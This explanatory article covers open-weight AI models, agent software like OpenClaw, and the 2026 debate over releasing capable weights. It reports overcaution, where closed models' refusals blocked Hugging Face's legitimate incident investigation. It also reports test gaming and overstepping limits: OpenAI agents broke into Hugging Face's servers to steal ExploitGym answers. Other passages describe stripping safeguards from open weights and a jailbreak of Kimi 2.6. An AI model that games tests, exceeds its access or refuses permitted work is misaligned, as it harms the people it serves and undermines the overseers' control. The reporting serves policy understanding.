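# Open-weight models and open-source agents: what freely released model weights change on the internet

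## What open weights and open-source agents are, and who can run them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude instead keep their models on servers they control and sell access. Since late 2025, people have also widely adopted free programs that connect a model to a web browser, an email account or a command line and let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. A person who combines a downloaded model with such a program has a system that acts on the internet and that the model's developer cannot monitor or recall. Security researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether releasing capable weights endangers or protects the web. Some argue that releases will continue regardless, so websites and networks should prepare for them.

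### Weights and degrees of openness

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and agents, is a long calculation. It takes in text, cut into tokens (short words or pieces of words), and produces a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation, and a capable model has billions of them. They begin as random values. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction with the token that follows in a sample of text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and scored answers, so that it follows instructions but refuses some of them. This trained tendency to refuse is a built-in safeguard, and it is stored in the same weights as everything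 else the model can do, not in a separate rule or switch.

An open-weight model is stored as a set of large files containing numbers, plus a short description of how to arrange them. Anyone who has the files can run the model with free software. They can also change it by training it further or editing the numbers directly. Changing a released model's behavior in these ways is usually called tampering.

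Developers differ in how much they publish. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* sorts models into closed, open-weight and open-source. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, don't publish the weights, training code or data. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, publish the weights but not necessarily the rest. Developers of open-source models publish the weights, training code and information about the training data, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and rebuild it. Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium released in 2025, is one of the few open-source models.

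Many people say "open source" when they mean open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the code and enough detail about the training data to recreate a similar system, as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the detail about data that this definition requires.

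Licences vary as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest recent release from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has its own licence. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, users may modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The same brand can include both open and closed models. Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen3.8-27B, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on 16 November 2026, among the closed models.

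### The path of a request

A request for a model to check a company's login page for security holes could come from the company's staff or from an attacker.

When someone uses Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, their text and an account identifier go to servers run by Anthropic or a cloud partner. The provider can refuse the user at that point. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer limits on security and biology work, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. If the provider accepts the request, it may then go through a filter, often a smaller model that classifies requests as permitted or forbidden. Filters also block some harmless work, though TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version. Fable 5.2 then produces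 a reply, which may be a refusal, and another filter can cut the reply off before the user sees it.

The provider can also keep a record of conversations, and its staff can search it for patterns that no single request reveals, close accounts and notify the authorities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this after it found customers using Claude in ways that could help someone develop biological weapons. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans are service safeguards, which the provider runs around the model and which work only on traffic that passes through its servers. The provider can also withdraw the model from everyone at once. Anthropic has promised only that it will not withdraw Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

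A downloaded model handles the same request on the user's own machine. The user first downloads the weights, typically from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million models. The chipmaker Nvidia bought the site in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Hugging Face can record the download and later delete its own copy, but not the user's. After the download, no company receives the request or the reply, so none can filter them, log them or close an account over them. Any record of the exchange is one the user made. The model's built-in safeguards still apply, but a user who has the files can tamper with them. To stop the model, someone has to reach the machine, its power supply or its network connection. The owner of the login page will see visits from some internet address, but not the instruction that prompted them.

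The same privacy appeals to hospitals and banks. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Swissinfo that with a local model, sensitive data "just stays totally in-house". Nino Antulov-Fantulin of ETH Zurich says financial institutions in Switzerland are interested because they do not want to send client information to distant servers.

In a third route, which falls between these two and carries a great deal of traffic, a hosting company downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access. Like Anthropic, the host can read, filter, log and refuse requests. The model's developer does not see these requests, and a user banned by one host can get the same model from another. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to hundreds of models at dozens of providers, makes switching hosts easy, but it also handles the text. An operator can also rent bare servers from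 a cloud company and load the weights there. The cloud company can cut off the servers, but it does not normally read what goes through them.

Developers have adapted their releases to the hosts. Florian Brand says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) that a year ago developers published a model and fixed the software for running it afterwards, so hardly anyone could use it for a while. Now the hosts are often ready on the first day, or the developer withholds the weights for a few weeks. Moonshot did the latter with K3.1 Pro, opening paid access through its own service, Kimi, on 23 October and releasing the weights by 4 November, as promised.

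### How agent software works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Agent software gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model and the software together make an agent, and the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it is the operator.

An operator might send the message "Find out when the city museum opens on Sunday and put a visit in my calendar" from a phone. The software combines this goal with standing instructions, a description of each available tool and any saved notes that seem relevant, and sends the text to the model. The model returns a short plan and a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the details it needs in a fixed format. Here the tool is "web search" and the detail is the museum's name. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which returns a tool call for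 the calendar. The software makes the entry, adds a confirmation to the text and sends it back again. When the model returns a plain sentence with no tool call, the loop ends and the sentence appears on the operator's phone.

The software carries out every action in this sequence. The model produces text, and whether that text leads to a calendar entry, a sent email or a deleted folder depends on which tools the operator has connected and whether the software asks for permission first. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software saves notes to files and adds them to the model's input when a later task needs them. The model's context window limits how much it can take in at once, and for K3.1 Pro that limit is about one million tokens.

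OpenClaw is the best-known program of this kind. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay. He later renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to "Claude", and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars (a mark of approval) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and other developers had made 47,700 copies of the code to work on. Steinberger announced in February that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

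The program runs on the operator's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal, Telegram and Discord. Anyone can extend it with "skills", folders containing a plain-text file that explains how to do a particular job and which tools to call. Steinberger chose the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, which lets people copy, change and sell the program as long as they keep the copyright notice. The program is designed to have wide access to email, calendars and files, and its sandbox (a closed-off area for running untrusted code) is still off by default in version 2.0, released in August 2026. Several incidents in 2026 stemmed from this wide access.

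OpenClaw does not include a model, so the operator chooses one in the settings. Claude, GPT and DeepSeek all work, because the software only requires text in the expected format. Programs that run models locally commonly accept requests in the same form as hosted services, so switching between them can be a matter of changing the address and model name. The tools, passwords and saved notes stay where they are. An open-source agent that uses a closed model is still subject to the model provider's filters and bans. But if the provider closes the account, the operator can switch to an open-weight model and keep using the same agent, though it may be less capable.

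### Who can run what

Memory is the main obstacle to running a model. A computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory, and the space they take is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits, which shrinks the files but reduces quality somewhat.

Open-weight models range from under a billion weights to nearly three trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion, is towards the small end. It takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits, and the 4-bit version fits on a good gaming graphics card. The company PrismML has compressed it to 5.9 gigabytes, under two bits per weight, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. In a demonstration described in *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary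 Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (HeadTopics, 2026), the compressed model made 180 tool calls without an internet connection while it found a software bug, wrote a fix and tested it. PrismML staged that demonstration itself, and one success is little evidence of how often the model fails.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly a hundred times larger. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This design, called mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed for each token, but the machine still has to store every weight. Even at 4 bits per weight, that takes 1,400 gigabytes, not counting working memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so an operator using eight-chip servers needs two of them. Huawei has announced support for the model on its own Ascend chips,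 which matters to Chinese companies that cannot freely buy Nvidia's.

Few individuals have such equipment, so most users of the largest open models rent access. Consistent with this, models under one billion weights account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's figures. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since one hosting company can serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

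Rented access costs little. These are list prices in November 2026, which TecAdmin collected for the closed models and Metro Libre gives for Kimi:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens in | Price per million tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $2.00 | $10.00 |
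| Qwen4-Max | closed | $1.50 | $4.50 |

OpenAI sells its second model for exactly what Moonshot charges, so open weights do not guarantee a lower price. The cheapest offers are smaller open models. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists Llama 4 Scout at $0.10 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at $0.14 per million input tokens. The input price matters most for agents, because the software sends the growing text back to the model at every step. A task of 100 steps averaging 20,000 input tokens each uses two million input tokens, which cost $16 on Fable 5.2, $4 on K3.1 Pro and $0.28 on MiMo-V2.5, before the discounts many providers give for repeated text.

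Customers have shifted toward open-weight models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American users sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a congressional report cited in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). Gillin cites a similar shift at Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway also passes requests to many models. The open-weight share there rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These shares probably overstate the public's use of open models, because both companies attract developers who compare models and prices, while most people go straight to a chatbot's own website. But the shares also leave out models that people run on their own machines. The average price per token across all models on OpenRouter, open and closed, fell by 83% between January and November, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils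 open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026).

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The argument over release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, and published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files publicly, and Meta could not get them back. Its next model, Llama 2, was free for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed most commercial use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, under the MIT licence. Its results came close to those of OpenAI's o1, which only paying customers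 could use. In August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models at the end of 2026. Their main model families are Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.ai's GLM. GLM-5.3 came out on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Other developers have built more than 170,000 variants on Qwen alone, according to Hugging Face figures reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Amazon's Ergo, which was released around the start of December. But most of the very large open models that American companies published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a count relayed by 腾讯科技. On 3 December, Raschka's *How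 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 for Ergo.

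## The case that releasing capable weights endangers the web

People who think that capable open weights endanger the web usually begin with the ability to break into computers. A lag of three to six months matters a great deal for that ability, though it hardly matters for writing better summaries. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build exploits by itself, and kept it from the general public. (An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow.) In late September Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had published the weights of a model with similar abilities.

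### Five premises

1. Nobody can recall a release. In the summer of 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, notes that the bill does not cover open-weight models, which "cannot have a kill switch".

2. Nobody can monitor private use. An attacker who downloads a model works with "zero visibility to any provider or defender", as Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin put it in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to manage whole teams of private hacking agents, which would carry out the stages of a break-in with only occasional supervision.

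3. Users can remove the built-in safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past those of GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open weights are "effectively meaningless".

4. Open models reach dangerous abilities within months of closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on its security tests. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured six to ten months.

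5. The web's software and institutions adapt more slowly than that. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme for defenders, the company wrote that securing the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI abilities were likely to advance substantially within months.

The first three premises hold for every open-weight model, even one too weak to harm anybody. They show that a mistaken release would be permanent. The argument that a particular release is a mistake also depends on the model being able to do serious damage. The short lag and slow software repairs explain why such a model would arrive before the web was ready for it.

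### From premises to policies

Each premise supports a different policy. If nobody can recall a release, someone should test the model beforehand. If users can strip out the safeguards, testers should examine a stripped copy, because that is the version a criminal would run. The lack of monitoring is a reason not to rely on terms of use and account bans. It is also a reason not to forbid law-abiding companies to use a model, since criminals would keep using it. Because open models follow closed ones so quickly, withholding a closed model gains months of protection at most. Software is repaired slowly, which is a reason to spend those months fixing it.

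To conclude that a developer should never publish a model above some level of ability, one must also believe that no safeguard can survive release and that defenders will never catch up with models above that level. People who accept all five premises still disagree about these two claims.

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leaves both questions open. He set out his position in reply to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026 that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. The letter's immediate cause was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had come close to the best American models and prompted talk of banning Chinese ones.

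Anthropic published Amodei's answer three days later. He says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, because the worst such model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His secondary fear is of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, for the reasons in the first three premises. But he says banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

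He proposes three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

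Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too.

Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, but not with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The example does not apply directly to the web, because copying a finished software fix to millions of machines costs almost nothing, though many owners are slow to install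 it.

Amodei says that whether anyone can make open-weight models safe "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He mentions modular training research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as one promising approach.

By September Anthropic had drawn policy conclusions from its own tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the company wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, including GLM-5.3's successors. It also wants developers to put safeguards around models with advanced cyber abilities, and defenders to have access to models of comparable strength. But Anthropic's researchers easily removed GLM-5.3's safeguards. Until someone builds a safeguard that survives tampering, the developer of an open-weight model could meet a strict safeguard requirement only by weakening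 the model's hacking skills or keeping the weights private. The policy could therefore stop the release of the most capable open-weight models, though it would not ban open-weight models as a category.

### The stronger version

Mowshowitz accepts that consequence. He writes that open-weight models at the frontier of ability are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", because anyone can remove their restrictions. He grants that people can reasonably disagree about how capable a model must be before this matters, and admits that the level has turned out higher than he expected. Around the end of July, he thought open models would probably match Mythos within a year. That would leave three options: repair enough software in time, accept the damage, or find a way to make open models safe despite their abilities. He thinks the last is impossible and expects a mixture of the other two, followed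 by the same problem with the next generation of models.

Mowshowitz also argues that no law can guarantee everyone the right to publish any open model and still prevent catastrophes. He thinks withholding dangerous weights would leave people freer in the long run. If dangerous systems run on private machines everywhere, he expects a government that wants to keep control to resort to mass surveillance or something more authoritarian. A state could also respond to the same threat with better computer security. For researchers who need to study a model's inner workings, he favours supervised access, provided the developer doesn't just hand out download links, as Meta did with the first LLaMA.

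In a related argument, some people on AI safety forums say it is implausible that a developer's safeguards would hold for every operator who turns an open model into an agent. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful tasks and removes material on biological weapons from its training data. Thousands of operators then download the model, alter the weights and the agent software, and connect it to a browser. An agent can now look up what the developer left out. It might also earn money, hire other agents, or assemble a new agent from parts of several open models. The safeguards would have to survive every one of these steps.

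The argument is a thought experiment, though Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, has demonstrated one of the steps. CBS News reports that Mindgard's researcher persuaded Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions, and the model then wrote instructions for a second assistant with even fewer limits. This took a specialist a week of deliberate effort, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

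### Project Glasswing and the head start

If similar abilities will reach everyone within months, the first developer to have them can at least give defenders access before attackers get it. Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 for this purpose. Its partners use Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws, the code's maintainers write fixes, and users install them. If a flaw is fixed this way before attackers have a comparable model, they can't exploit that flaw on updated machines.

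The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The model's early finds suggest there was much to repair. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The programmers responsible had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

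Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Fasano and colleagues suggest that GLM-5.3, released on 4 September, is the first comparable model available to the public. If so, the head start lasted 150 days from the launch of Glasswing, and about three months for the organisations that joined in June.

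Those figures leave the benefit uncertain. The 10,000 figure counts the flaws found, but protection depends on how many the partners fixed and how many users installed the fixes. Anthropic also chose who took part. Repairs to a browser or to Linux protect everyone who updates, but a company with its own old, private software gained little unless it was among the roughly 200 organisations with access. The advantage over attackers may also have been smaller than the dates suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. The security company Aisle claimed its own system beat Mythos in several tests, though it sells that system.

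Z.ai itself accepted the case for some delay. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to find serious flaws, but large organisations often need longer to install a fix.

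### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic makes its money from models that compete with open ones, many of which are cheaper. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic is the only frontier AI company that declined to sign the July letter, and that it is heading for a stock-market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Critics accuse it of using safety to shield its business from competition. The investor David Sacks compares Amodei's plans for regulation to the DMV, the American vehicle-licensing office with a reputation for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, responds that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

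Amodei denies the charge, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his reply to the letter, he points out that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies, and that he opposes one. The tests he wants would also apply to Anthropic. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about safety proposals in general, which he says put extra costs on the leading companies and leave everyone else alone. But Amodei's other two measures, on chips and distillation, would benefit Anthropic whatever his motives, because they would slow the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models.

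The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, and cheap models increase demand for both. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell closed models, which suggests that a company's business model doesn't settle its position. Mowshowitz's explanation is that they lost nothing by signing. Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

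Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its measurements, but nobody can recall a downloaded file, whatever that interest is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation independently judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by mid-September, about four months behind the American frontier. But the claim that Claude withstood the attacks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from Anthropic's own testing.

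### Where to draw the line

The premises also support different policies for models of different ability. A small model that summarises documents on a laptop is harmless enough to release permanently and without monitoring. Attackers already have the weights of GLM-5.3, so withholding a second model of equal strength would protect very little. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. That risk may be smaller than test scores imply, because attackers are still limited by their own skill. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that many of the AI-written attack programs researchers had found in circulation were not very good. The argument for withholding is strongest for a model much more capable than any already public, particularly if it could help someone start a pandemic.

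Some people accept most of the premises and still oppose withholding weights. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on tightening computer security. Mowshowitz replies that defenders can only prepare for threats they have thought of, and that past some level of AI ability such preparation will not be enough. Withholding weights also has a drawback. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but concedes that they also remove any gatekeeper who could keep the AI from criminals.

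Amodei would set the threshold by testing each model before release. But he refers only to "sufficiently capable" models, and Mowshowitz to "sufficiently advanced" ones. Neither names a test score or demonstrated ability at which a developer should keep the weights private.

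## The case that open weights make the web safer and freer

Supporters of open weights accept that nobody can recall a release, but they see this partly as an advantage, because no company or government can take a published model away from people who rely on it. Their safety argument is mainly that defenders, the people who repair software and investigate break-ins, need capable models they can run and adapt without a provider's permission. Supporters also argue that outsiders can find faults in public weights, sensitive data can stay on its owner's machines, costs fall, and a choice of suppliers stops a few firms from controlling a basic technology. Their best example is an incident in July 2026.

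### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as most of the world's open models, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that used two weaknesses in the site's dataset-processing software to run its own code on a company machine. The attacker took control of that machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had altered the public models.

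A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. The staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out which credentials the attacker had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. CBS News names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

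Hugging Face's team turned to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Agents using the model reconstructed the attack in hours, which Hugging Face estimates would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials in the log also stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. The following week, OpenAI said they were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, OpenAI said it had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests so that it could test their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents had been trying to steal the test's answers, according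 to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face engineer Lewis Tunstall compared the agents to a student who hacks into the teacher's laptop before an exam.

The attack came from models whose weights had never left a closed laboratory. Andrei Kucharavy, the security lead for the Swiss model Apertus, told Swissinfo that this was no coincidence and that the main problem is the lack of supervision of such laboratories. But a developer of open models could make the same mistake in a test. The attack also supports critics of open weights as much as it supports Kucharavy, because the models' refusals had been turned down, and critics fear people will do the same with downloaded weights.

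The blocked investigation is better evidence for open weights. Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts people's ability to secure software. Providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models, but this would help only teams that applied before the emergency, and they would still have to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

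Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in this lesson. It also had servers and engineers that many victims lack. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without such hardware would be helpless. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers, could run GLM-5.2 well enough, but nobody in the exchange offered a test to support this.

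### What outsiders can inspect and repair

Advocates often compare open weights to Linux, the free operating system whose code a large community examines and repairs. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, made a similar argument in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, in reply to Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, who had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Gilbert said that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. His foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which has a clear interest in promoting the comparison.

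Safety research depends on access to weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists studies that used open models to examine how a model's internal parts produce its answers, how little retraining removes its refusals, and how attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Makers of closed models learned of a weakness from that last finding, but attackers also gained a method. Open weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models.

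The comparison with Linux has limits. Programmers can correct faulty code by reading it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so researchers must infer a model's faults from its behaviour or from experiments on its internal calculations. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that some research needs the training data. Without it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has learned a bias from its data or has already seen the questions in a test. When a developer publishes a corrected model, the faulty copies stay in circulation. Linux users can ignore an update too, but most of them want the repair, whereas a criminal who finds a model's faults useful has no reason to replace it.

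### The industry letter of July 2026

Eight days after the Hugging Face disclosure, the company and 24 others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter Amodei replied to. Two days before they signed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories also want the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and address unlawful copying through narrower rules.

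The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an AI Frontiers article arguing for frontier open models, goes further and accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise equal closed one. The signatories answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

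Defenders could get comparable models without public weights if a provider gave vetted defenders access to a closed model, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. The signatories would reply that a few providers should not decide who counts as a defender, which is an argument about power as well as safety.

CBS News puts the number of signatories at more than 70, but that was a stage in a longer count. Microsoft reported more than 270 by 3 August. What they sell varies a good deal:

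| Business | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel |
| Cloud computing and model hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI |
| Open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection |
| Mainly closed models | OpenAI, Google |
| Computer security | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler |
| Services that can use cheaper models | Uber, Spotify, DoorDash |

Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the OpenClaw project also signed. None of the leading Chinese developers did. The security companies' support is notable because attacks harm their customers, but more attacks can also bring these companies more business. The State of AI describes the signatories as a coalition of interests and adds that this does not make their argument wrong.

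### Who controls a basic technology

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks dependence on one model would be dangerous. He told Axios that the world would be much more vulnerable if everything relied on "one single point of attack, one single source of failure". In a post on X quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*, he wrote that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier. He also dismisses most fears of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. In a later statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, he called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for open and closed models alike.

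Kapoor and colleagues call this danger monoculture, meaning that many products depend on one model and share its faults. They cite as a precedent Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploited weaknesses in processors used by a large share of the world's computers. They expect open models to reduce the problem because users can change them. But the modified models may still share faults. A weakness in Qwen, for example, could survive in many of its variants.

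Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest arguments for open models are preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). She does not support release automatically, and in 2023 she led a paper on its dangers, which Kapoor and colleagues examined.

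The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may discuss, whom it may serve and when to withdraw it. That matters more as people come to rely on such models to get information and write messages. With open weights, a newspaper or a small country's government can set different rules, and it can keep using the model even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes the licence for later versions.

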